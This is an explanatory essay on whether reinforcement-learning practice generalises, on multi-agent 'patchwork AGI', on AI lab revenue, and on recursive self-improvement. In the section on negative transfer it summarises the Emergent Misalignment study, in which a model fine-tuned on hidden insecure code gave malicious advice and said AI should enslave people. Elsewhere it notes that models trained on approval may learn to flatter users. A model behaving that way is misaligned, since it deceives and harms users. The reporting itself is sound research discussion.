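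Some of the other gains are less impressive than they look. Huan and colleagues summarise them in a transferability index, which is the average proportional gain on a group of tests divided by the average proportional gain in mathematics, times 100. For tests that need little reasoning, the reinforcement-learning copy has an index of 29. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The low starting score also suggests that the untrained model often didn't give its answers in the expected format. Learning the format would raise the score without improving comprehension. This may also explain some of the enormous gain that both methods produced on the planning test.

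Huan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because the model learns from its own attempts and so needs to change less. They found that the model trained this way stayed closer to the original model in its word choices. In mathematics, the changes were mostly in words such as "But" and "So", which mark steps in an argument. Their measurements of the network's internal activity support this explanation less clearly. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for the imitation copy in the table, a tiny difference compared with the gap in their scores.

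### Six subjects compared

Cheng and colleagues asked which subjects benefit from practice in others. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do) and questions about tables. They then tested every copy on all six. They found much the same pattern in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

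Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose readily after training on a different subject, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training on the same subject. Within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects helped most on the easier tests and barely helped on the hardest.

This is also evidence that training on code helps other kinds of reasoning, since code was one of the subjects in which practice improved scores on the easier mathematics tests. It doesn't show that code is special, though. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any practice at reasoning helps it use what it learned. They cite earlier work in which even random rewards raised a model's mathematics scores.

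Giving the original model many more attempts can show whether training has added a new skill or made an old one more reliable. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on the full Guru collection. When the original and trained models each had 64 attempts per problem, the original caught up on a set of competition problems. The training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the trained model solved problems that the original did not, but it had practised this type of puzzle. Three models of the same size that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored between 0.07 and 1.0 on zebra puzzles, compared with 39.4 for the Guru model.

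So training on mathematics barely helped with a kind of puzzle that a mathematician would find familiar. Training on a mixture of all six subjects matched or beat training on a single subject in most tests, with little sign that the subjects interfered with each other. Specialist models kept some advantage in their own subjects, and one maths-trained model scored 87.0 on MATH500, compared with 77.3 for the Guru model.

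The two tests outside the six subjects are the most relevant to general intelligence. Among four models of its size, the smaller Guru model came third on one test and second on the other, behind models with narrower training. The larger Guru model came first on both, by 5.5 points on one and only 0.2 on the other. Broader training may therefore have helped a little with unfamiliar tasks, at least in the larger model, but six subjects were not enough to make much difference.

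### From Snake to geometry

Mathematics and programming have a lot in common, so a more surprising result would come from training on something that looks unrelated. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model has to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two views of an object and decides whether the rotation between them is 90 or 180 degrees.

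After training on both games, the model's average score rose from 44.8 to 57.1 in geometry and from 54.9 to 81.7 on arithmetic about scenes of coloured blocks. Its score on a broader set of visual mathematics tests rose only from 47.7 to 50.6, and its general visual ability hardly changed. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and Rotation with questions about angles and lengths, so the model seems to have gained particular spatial skills rather than better reasoning in general.

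Xie and colleagues also ran controls on the version trained only on Snake. When they marked random moves as correct, the gains almost vanished, so the model must have learned something from the game itself. When they trained it to imitate correct answers instead of using rewards, its geometry score fell from 44.8 to 32.1, which agrees with Huan and colleagues' results.

However, Xie and colleagues had used GPT-4o to add mathematical hints to the games, such as calculating distances along the grid to find the nearest apple. Without these hints, the gain on the broad mathematics tests shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3, but most of the gain on block scenes and about half of the gain in geometry remained. Some transfer from games to spatial problems is therefore real, but the evidence that Snake alone teaches mathematics is much weaker.

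### Transfer over longer distances

Tasks involving spreadsheets, shops and web pages pose an extra difficulty because the model has to act over many steps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes between testing an agent on new tasks in the environment where it practised and testing it in a different environment, with different things to see and do. The second test is harder, and doing well on it is better evidence of generality.

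*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) suggests that transfer weakens as the new environment becomes less like the old one. An agent practised in automatically generated environments. On the study's own scale, it gained 0.56 in kinds of environment it had practised in and 0.63 in new kinds of optimisation problem. It gained less, on average, where the environment changed the structure of the decision (0.24) or restricted how much the agent could investigate (0.16). It also improved on three outside tests with different interfaces, including a gain of 2.84 points on a test of tool use and a rise from 0.700 to 0.794 in the score for its travel plans.

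*CrossEnv* (2026) tests a more modest kind of transfer, to new combinations of familiar environments. For example, an agent might have practised with a calendar and with a spreadsheet, but never with both in one task. Training improved success on such combinations for models of all three sizes tested. The training tasks required at most 14 tool calls, but the two larger models also improved on tasks whose reference solutions took 24 to 28. The smallest model got worse at the longer tasks late in training. The improvement is encouraging for products, because much office work combines familiar tools in new ways, but the study doesn't test whether an agent can handle a tool it has never used.

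*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 environments, argues that transfer between tasks depends on the mental abilities they share, not on their subject. Health care and web browsing, for instance, both rely heavily on drawing inferences. That fits the way Snake helped with coordinates. But the survey sorted environments by the abilities they seem to require, which doesn't show that practice in one improves performance in another.

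### When practice makes a model worse

Most of these studies found some negative transfer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents trained in one environment and tested in others. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights gained an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points in the unfamiliar environments, but some scores fell sharply. After the larger model trained in BabyAI, where an agent carries out simple instructions in a small grid world, its score in a simulated web shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

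*Gym-V* (2026) suggests that such losses occur because training can teach a default strategy that works in one environment and is wrong in another. An agent that had practised crossing a frozen lake got worse at 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles. In tasks where the model answers only once, broad training improved performance on other tasks, while narrow training harmed it. Games with many turns showed less transfer and more fragile gains. The paper's measure of "transfer breadth" adds up the gains from a training source and counts every loss as zero, so a source could score well even if it ruined several other skills.

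Training on harder problems can have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues compared a model trained on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty with one trained mostly on hard ones. The model trained mostly on hard problems scored higher on a competition test, 21.7 against 15.8, but 9.2 points lower on a fairly easy programming test.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour broadly without giving it any new skill. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked it about topics unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave people. The effect didn't appear when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a class. A change that spreads far beyond the training task is therefore not, by itself, a sign of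 growing general intelligence.

### Will enough environments produce general ability?

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that transfer has been disappointing so far because training has had too little variety. GPT-3's large and varied pretraining often made it unnecessary to fine-tune a model for each language task. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect reinforcement learning to have the same effect once models practise in thousands of different environments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds such environments.

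Barnett and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, to estimate how much practice this would take. A person spending five minutes on each problem would need almost six years of nonstop work. Raising the computing power for this stage a thousandfold, to match the largest pretraining runs, would require about 6,000 years of such work, and they settle on 10,000 as the right order of magnitude. Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so they propose giving models a detailed specification of an existing program and having them write a new one that behaves identically. The internet has many programs to copy, and the results can be scored objectively.

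Barnett and colleagues have a commercial reason to predict demand for training environments, but they doubt that teaching AI to copy software would lead to full automation, because an excellent programmer may still be a poor manager.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research company SSI, doubts that practice on more tasks addresses the basic problem. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem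 they can find and then generate more.

He also suspected that laboratories choose environments that will improve a model's benchmark scores at release. That would explain how a model can do very well on hard tests and still fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when a user complains about the second. He argued that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but not for mathematics or programming. If people still learn these with far less practice than models do, they must have a better way of learning.

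Laboratories pay to train models to use Excel and browse the web. Patel argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, since a person doesn't rehearse every piece of software before starting work. If models won't soon learn that way, he argues, AGI is not imminent.

One reply is that a laboratory needs only to automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then find a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating a researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides. Another reply is that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.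 His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do that, but they would have to train it again for the next laboratory's slides and for each of the hundred other small judgements in her day.

Patel's argument is effective against forecasts of a human-like learner within months. It is weaker against longer forecasts, because a company with customers today has good reason to teach its model Excel even if a better learner will make that work obsolete in three years. The argument also assumes that learning ability has to come from something other than the training environments. Barnett and colleagues expect practice in many environments to produce that ability, in which case the training would be a way to build a general learner rather than a substitute for one.

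The experiments support part of what Barnett and colleagues say. Mixed training did better than narrow training in the Guru study and in *Gym-V*, and practice in generated environments improved performance in outside tests. The studies show no sign of a sudden improvement beginning, but they can't rule one out at a much larger scale, because none came near thousands of environments or 10,000 years of work and their models had at most 32 billion weights. The larger Guru model's narrow lead on unfamiliar tests is encouraging, but it falls far short of what GPT-3 did with a few examples.

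The zebra puzzles support Sutskever's claim, and so does the web shop, since a person who spent a week on BabyAI would not forget how to shop. But he compares models with people, and none of these experiments gave people the same practice and tests. Training on mathematics alone also improved programming, which shows that models do generalise to some extent. His suspicion about benchmarks would be easier to check if laboratories published their lists of environments.

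Millidge suggests a way both sides could be partly right. He thinks pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because text contains so many different tasks. Training in enough environments might likewise make a model seem to generalise across office work. The model would do well in almost any job an employer tried it on, because it had practised something close to each one, but it might still need a new environment for a job nobody had thought to include.

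## Joining specialised systems together

Developers could keep each skill in its own system and connect the systems, instead of training every skill into one set of weights. Organisations already work like this. A hospital operates on hearts, reads scans, runs a laboratory and keeps accounts, although nobody on its staff can do all four. A collection of machines might likewise have general intelligence even though no single machine in it does, provided that the collection can also do jobs that none of its machines was built for.

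### Services that build services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services. A service performs a bounded task for a person or another system. One of his main examples is translation, where the task ends once the text is translated. A good translator may need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it uses this knowledge only to translate. Larger services call on smaller ones, and some services only coordinate others.

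Drexler pictured the space of all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile on it. Similar tasks lie close together, a broader service covers a larger area, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. To handle a request, the system can represent tasks and services as long lists of numbers and look for the nearest tile, much as an online shop matches a search to a product.

If no existing service can handle a request, the collection has to develop a new one. Drexler proposes that services for developing other services would do this. They would interpret what the user wants, suggest a design, build and test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. He argues that AI will be able to do this because developing AI consists of human tasks, and advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. The conclusion follows, but a sceptic about AGI would reject the second premise, since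 "all human tasks" includes the ones that need general intelligence. Drexler also acknowledged that people still had to define what automated searches for better network designs would search, and he expected this to continue for some time.

He saw no practical need for a single general agent, because people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. Such an agent would combine all its skills, and its means of acquiring new ones, in one self-modifying system with its own goals. He thought this would make the same functions harder to build and control without making them more useful. He still expected somebody to build such an agent unless others actively prevented it.

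Drexler's prediction included general intelligence. He wrote that the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Whether a collection of services counts as general intelligence depends mostly on the services that develop new ones, because the collection as a whole can learn only with them.

### Agents that trade skills

Drexler described a system that developers would build deliberately. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider one that might emerge without anyone planning it, which they call "patchwork AGI". It would consist of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. An agent that can't do part of a job would delegate it to one that can, or buy the skill in a market for agents.

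The argument for specialists is economic. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Developers also surround a model with instructions and control software for a particular field, which can make it worse at other things. Shared protocols, which let agents find and call one another, would turn these specialists into a network. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general intelligence will take longer to emerge.

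The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody adds a better coordinator. People might also do some of the work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives itself and hired people only for narrow jobs.

A patchwork AGI might have no launch date and would have no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A team that merely does better than its members wouldn't meet this standard.

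### One request from start to finish

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report written by four agents. Suppose a manager asks whether a supplier is in financial trouble. The work has five steps:

1. *Decomposition.* Agent A, the coordinator, decides that it needs recent news, the supplier's official filings, the main figures from those filings and an analysis of the trend.
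2. *Routing.* A chooses an agent for each part. B can search, C extracts figures from documents, and D can run code.
3. *Execution.* B finds the news and filings, C extracts revenue and net income, and D calculates how they have changed.
4. *Checking.* Some agent has to notice if C has mistaken thousands for millions, or compared nine months of revenue with twelve. The original example leaves this step out.
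5. *Assembly.* A combines the results into an answer.

Execution needs the least breadth, and routing needs little if the coordinator has good descriptions of the other agents. *OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) describes a system for managing energy use in buildings, with one coordinator and 11 specialists. Each specialist has a card listing its role, its abilities and the tools it may use. The specialists share 72 tools, but the system still only manages buildings, so combining many specialists doesn't by itself make a system general.

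Decomposing varied requests, by contrast, takes broad knowledge. Agent A has to know what a company in financial trouble looks like, and the next request may be about a skin rash or a lease. A programmer can write the decomposition in advance for one type of request, so that no part of the system has to be broad, but that system can't handle a new type. Checking and assembly also require some understanding of the whole job, because a figure can look fine in a table but make no sense given the news.

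Much of the generality therefore lies in the coordinator. It doesn't need every specialist's skill, just as an editor can commission and judge an article that she couldn't have written. Experiments are needed to find out how capable it must be. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator with only 8 billion weights, rewarding correct answers and adjusting the reward for cost, speed and the user's preferences. The coordinator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, compared with 35.1% for the much more expensive GPT-5.

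However, this coordinator could call GPT-5 as one of its tools. The result therefore shows that a small model can make good use of a broad one, but not that narrow systems can replace the broad one. *ToolOrchestra* also found that models without this training delegated badly. GPT-5 sent most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5.

Other experiments also found that the coordinator doesn't have to be the largest model. *Team of Thoughts* (2026) compared coordinators under fixed budgets. One with 20 billion weights averaged 80% on competition mathematics, compared with 27% for one with 235 billion, though the larger model was slightly ahead on programming. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mixed strong and weak models in teams that searched the web. Strong workers under a weak coordinator did better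 than weak workers under a strong one. But even the weak models in these studies were language models with broad training, so the studies didn't test a collection of narrow systems.

The financial report has a similar problem, because agents B, C and D may be supplying access to tools rather than intelligence. They differ mainly in their tools, and A might write the report alone if a developer gave it all of them.

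### Twenty steps in a row

A collection of systems also has to be reliable, because one bad result can spoil everything that depends on it. If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A job with twenty steps therefore succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

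Checking can improve these figures a lot. Suppose a checker catches a share *d* of the failures and the agent gets one more attempt at each failure it catches. The chance of success at a step becomes

*r* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.988. The table gives the chance that all twenty steps succeed.

| Share of failures caught | Steps at 95% | Steps at 99% |
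|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| Four-fifths | 79% | 96% |
| All | 95% | 99.8% |

These figures are optimistic. They are based on the assumption that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but an agent that misread a blurred scan will probably misread it again. A different system may be more useful for the second attempt, and Drexler recommended independent systems as checks on one another for a related reason. The figures also depend on the checker never rejecting good work. If it wrongly rejects a tenth of correct results, and the second attempts go through unchecked, the 79% in the table falls to 71%. Some steps, such as sending a payment, also can't simply be repeated.

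Kim and colleagues measured how checking affected factual errors. In teams where a coordinator or other agents reviewed the work, the error rate was 22.7% lower on average than for a single agent. In teams without review, it was 4.6% higher. If checking removed 22.7% of the failures at each step, a twenty-step job with 95% reliable steps would succeed about 45% of the time instead of 36%, which is a useful gain but far less than a good checker could achieve.

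The same paper also reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, from logs, of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not of how often the teams fail. By the paper's measure of failed tasks, teams did only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as badly as single agents.

### Teams against single agents

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and instructions, and similar computation limits. The table compares the success rates of single agents with those of teams under a coordinator.

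| Task | Single agent | Team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Teams whose members debated did somewhat better than this on web research and office tasks. Teams whose members never communicated did worst at planning, with a success rate of 17.0%. Across all tasks and structures, using a team had an average effect of −0.3%.

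Much of the difference depends on whether the work divides into separate jobs. In financial analysis, one agent can study news about regulation while another reads filings and a third looks at the company's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. The messages between them took up computation that the agents could have used for planning.

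Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb from a statistical model of their results. Extra agents tend to help if a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and to do harm if it succeeds more often. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves little room for improvement but coordination still adds overhead. The rule correctly predicted whether extra agents would help or harm in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, though each case used only 20 tasks. The underlying pattern is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks.

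*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, with another model playing the customer. In each team, a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. In 13 valid comparisons, the team did worse than a single agent 12 times and tied once. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In two cases the rule predicted that the team would win, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

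The team's design may partly explain this defeat. The coordinator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. Their result is therefore strong evidence against that team but weaker evidence against teams in general.

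Some earlier successes of multi-agent teams may have come from using more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. When both had the same number of tokens for reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams. The paper's theoretical explanation is that passing information between agents can lose some of it but can't add any. For example, a coordinator that receives only a worker's summary can't recover what the summary left out. Teams should become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team has more computation.

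*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents designed by software with a single model that answered each question several times and chose the most common answer. The software-designed teams consistently did worse, at up to ten times the cost. They also did worse than teams designed by experts on a dataset where the study compared both. This matters for patchwork AGI, which would have to form a suitable team for each new job without an expert to design it.

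### One broad model with tools

Some of the evidence for Drexler's view has also weakened. In 2019, he pointed out that separate networks recognised faces, classified images, chose Go moves and translated sentences, and he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for all four tasks. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month later. Broad models have since replaced many systems built from specialised parts. IBM's Watson needed many separate scoring methods to answer quiz questions, whereas GPT-3, a single network, could answer such questions. A coding agent now plans, writes and tests a program with one model and a few general tools.

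This doesn't refute Drexler's model, because he defined services by what they do, not by how they work. One language model could provide translation, programming and a hundred other services, but the generality of the collection would then come mostly from that language model. The tools it uses, such as a search engine or a calculator, may still be narrow, but they only carry out steps it selects.

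The reply based on cost is more persuasive. On a customer service test, the coordinator trained by Su and colleagues called a large model in about 40% of its steps and beat an agent that used the large model for every step. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a coordinator with 8 billion weights, which reached 84.3% accuracy at a total cost of $72.70, the best accuracy and lowest cost among the strong systems in the comparison. The rival coordinators included GPT-5 and could call the same models and tools, so the saving came from better delegation, not from replacing a broad model with specialists.

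Specialised models can also be more accurate. In the Guru experiments, a model trained on mathematics scored higher on a mathematics test than a more broadly trained model of the same size. A company that handles thousands of similar requests therefore has good reason to use specialised models, even if one broad model could do all the work.

These advantages explain why companies might build collections, but they don't show that a collection can be general without a general member. Kim and colleagues took a small step towards testing this with 13 teams that mixed different models. Under a coordinator, the mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The researchers left teams of models trained for different subjects to future work. A direct test of the patchwork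 claim would give such a team tasks that every member fails alone, even with all the team's tools and the same total budget.

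## What products contribute: money, usage data and research labour

A narrow product can help its maker build a general system, even if a collection of narrow products never becomes general itself. The maker can spend the revenue on research and may be able to train on records of how customers use the product. If the product writes software, the maker's engineers can also use it to build the next model.

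### From revenue to larger models

A product of any kind can raise money for AI research. Amazon and Google grew rich largely on shopping and advertising, which rely heavily on recommender systems, and both now invest in Anthropic. A company that sells language models funds the research more directly, by spending its income on computing power to train a larger model and then selling access to that too.

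Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* summarises figures published by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, while computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power, so both slightly more than tripled. This fits the idea that revenue pays for computing, but more chips also let a company serve more customers, so each probably increases the other.

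Annualised revenue usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve, but companies count it differently. In late September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's figure at about $70 billion. The Financial Times then cited documents that put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* instead attributes the higher number to investors, who took an estimate of $40 billion for August and added 70% growth to it.

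Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, is firmer evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. Spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Anthropic therefore spent about 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, down from about two dollars a year earlier.

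By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it had promised to spend much more than that. The Wall Street Journal counted about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, and thezvi puts all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep investing.

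The News' *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* and Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* give figures for OpenAI's revenue during the year, taken from earlier reports by The Information and Bloomberg.

| Period | Company | Revenue | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | OpenAI | Over $25 billion, annualised | Press report (The News) |
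| August 2026 | OpenAI | Over $40 billion, annualised | Press report from unnamed people (Financial Express) |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | Close to $50 billion, annualised | Press report on documents for investors (Hürriyet Daily News) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion, annualised | Company statement (Financial Express) |
| January to June 2026 | Anthropic | $16.3 billion, actual | Prospectus (Hindustan Times) |
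| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion, annualised | Press report (Business Today) |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | $16.8 billion, actual | Press report (thezvi) |

Anthropic's computing bill includes the cost of running Claude for customers, so only part of it goes into new models. Scaling has diminishing returns, as the four GPT-2 models showed. Revenue also pays for researchers and failed experiments, which matter more if general intelligence needs a new idea. Revenue can speed up any of these approaches, but a company can earn a lot without learning which one works.

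OpenAI said in 2019 that Microsoft's $1 billion investment would support its work on AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 revision of the companies' contract, under which Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and Microsoft also had rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032. Without the panel, OpenAI would have decided a question in which it had a financial interest. The panel would still have to decide what counts as AGI, because the definition in OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify which work is economically valuable or how to compare a machine's performance with people's.

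### What users' corrections can teach

Customers can also supply training data that isn't on the web. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to sort some orders by date. The assistant writes ten lines, and she changes one of them because the dates have the day before the month. Her tests pass, and she keeps the result. If she allows it, the maker can use this record in several ways:

- The maker can fine-tune the model on her corrected version, which makes the right line more likely next time.
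- It can treat the two versions as a comparison, with hers as the better one, and train a separate model to score answers from many such comparisons.
- It can turn her request and tests into a training environment.

The second method needs a way to turn choices into scores. A common one assumes that if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

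Scores of 2 and 1 give a predicted 73% chance that the person chose the first answer. If the person chose the second, training raises its score and lowers the other's. After enough comparisons, the scoring model can rate answers that no person has seen, and its ratings can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Usage records are plentiful but unreliable. OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Financial Express. But a user may accept code with a hidden fault, or reject a good answer because she has changed her mind. A model trained on users' approval may also learn to flatter them. Many businesses don't let suppliers train models on their private code or documents, which would teach a model the most about their work.

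A fleet of cars can use a similar loop. When a person takes over from the driving software, the car saves the video from the seconds before. Engineers look for similar scenes in other recordings, train the software on what careful drivers did, test it and send an update to every car. The main advantage of a fleet is that it encounters rare events more often. Suppose a mattress falls off the lorry in front once in ten million miles. A single test car covering 300 miles a day would encounter this about once every 91 years, while a million cars each driving 30 miles a day would record it three times a day.

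The driving data makes the software better at driving. It might also help a delivery robot, which has to predict how people and bicycles move. If LeCun is right that machines mainly lack an understanding of the physical world, the recordings could be more useful to general AI than their present use suggests. But in the Gato experiments, earlier training helped most with tasks that resembled it, so motorway video probably won't help with an unrelated task such as reviewing a lease. A proper test would train one robot with the driving data and one without it, then compare how much practice each needs to learn a new household job.

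Coding data probably improve a wider range of abilities than driving data do. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on programming also improved performance on some mathematics problems. A company can also use its coding assistant to improve the software that trains the next one, which it can't do with a self-driving system.

### Wider products and the pull of the market

Companies have already turned coding tools into office agents. Anthropic has Cowork, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT Work for a wider range of professional tasks than its coding product, Codex. The models in these products were already general-purpose, but using them for office work could still make later models broader. Coding tools produce mostly data about code, while office use adds invoices, calendars and complaints, along with people's corrections of the agent's work.

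Commercial success can also narrow research, as Nilsson warned when he described the field's move to specialised programs. Friar said that OpenAI would prioritise "practical adoption" in 2026, and the company planned to test advertisements in ChatGPT. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers. A company that relies so heavily on two customers has good reason to address their complaints before it works on a problem that may take five years.

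Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in 2024 to avoid this pressure. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe system far more capable than people. By his November 2025 interview with Patel, he saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. Gradual release would expose the company to some of that pressure, though it could still release much less often than a company that depends on monthly sales.

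Market demand is less harmful to general AI when customers want what researchers also need. Programming is the obvious example. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* points out that Claude Code became indispensable to Anthropic's own developers as well as to its customers, so money spent improving it also goes into Anthropic's research tools. Learning continuously on the job is a less certain example, because customers would like it but may keep paying for models that can't do it.

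### Good's argument, with a narrower start

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, argued in 1965 that machines could take over the work of improving machines. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

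Good's machine is already general when the process begins, so his argument can't show how to get there from narrow AI. A more recent version starts with less:

1. A system becomes good at programming, running experiments and reading the results, which make up much of AI research.
2. Researchers who use it find improvements faster.
3. Some of these improvements make models broader, and better at research too.
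4. The process continues until it produces AGI.

The best argument that a narrow product could lead to AGI is that it could help people do AI research. The product wouldn't need to understand a family quarrel or fold a shirt, and it wouldn't have to become a general system itself. People would do most of the work at first, so the argument holds even if the product can't replace a research team.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better performance on general tasks may not help with the research activities that slow development down, and that more research output may not produce better systems. For example, a team could run ten times as many experiments but only test variations on the same idea. Even if better performance does help with that research, and the research does produce better systems, the gains may shrink with each round.

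### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues model this question mathematically. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training computation. By one simple measure, *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Let *C* be the capability of AI models. Better algorithms raise *C*, and more capable models help find even better algorithms.

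The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. Progress has a self-sustaining acceleration if

*r* + (*c* × *h*) > 1

Here *r* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which people find new ones, and it is low if people find the easy ideas first. *c* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and *h* measures how much an increase in model capability raises the rate of new improvements. The condition applies when research staff and computing power are held constant.

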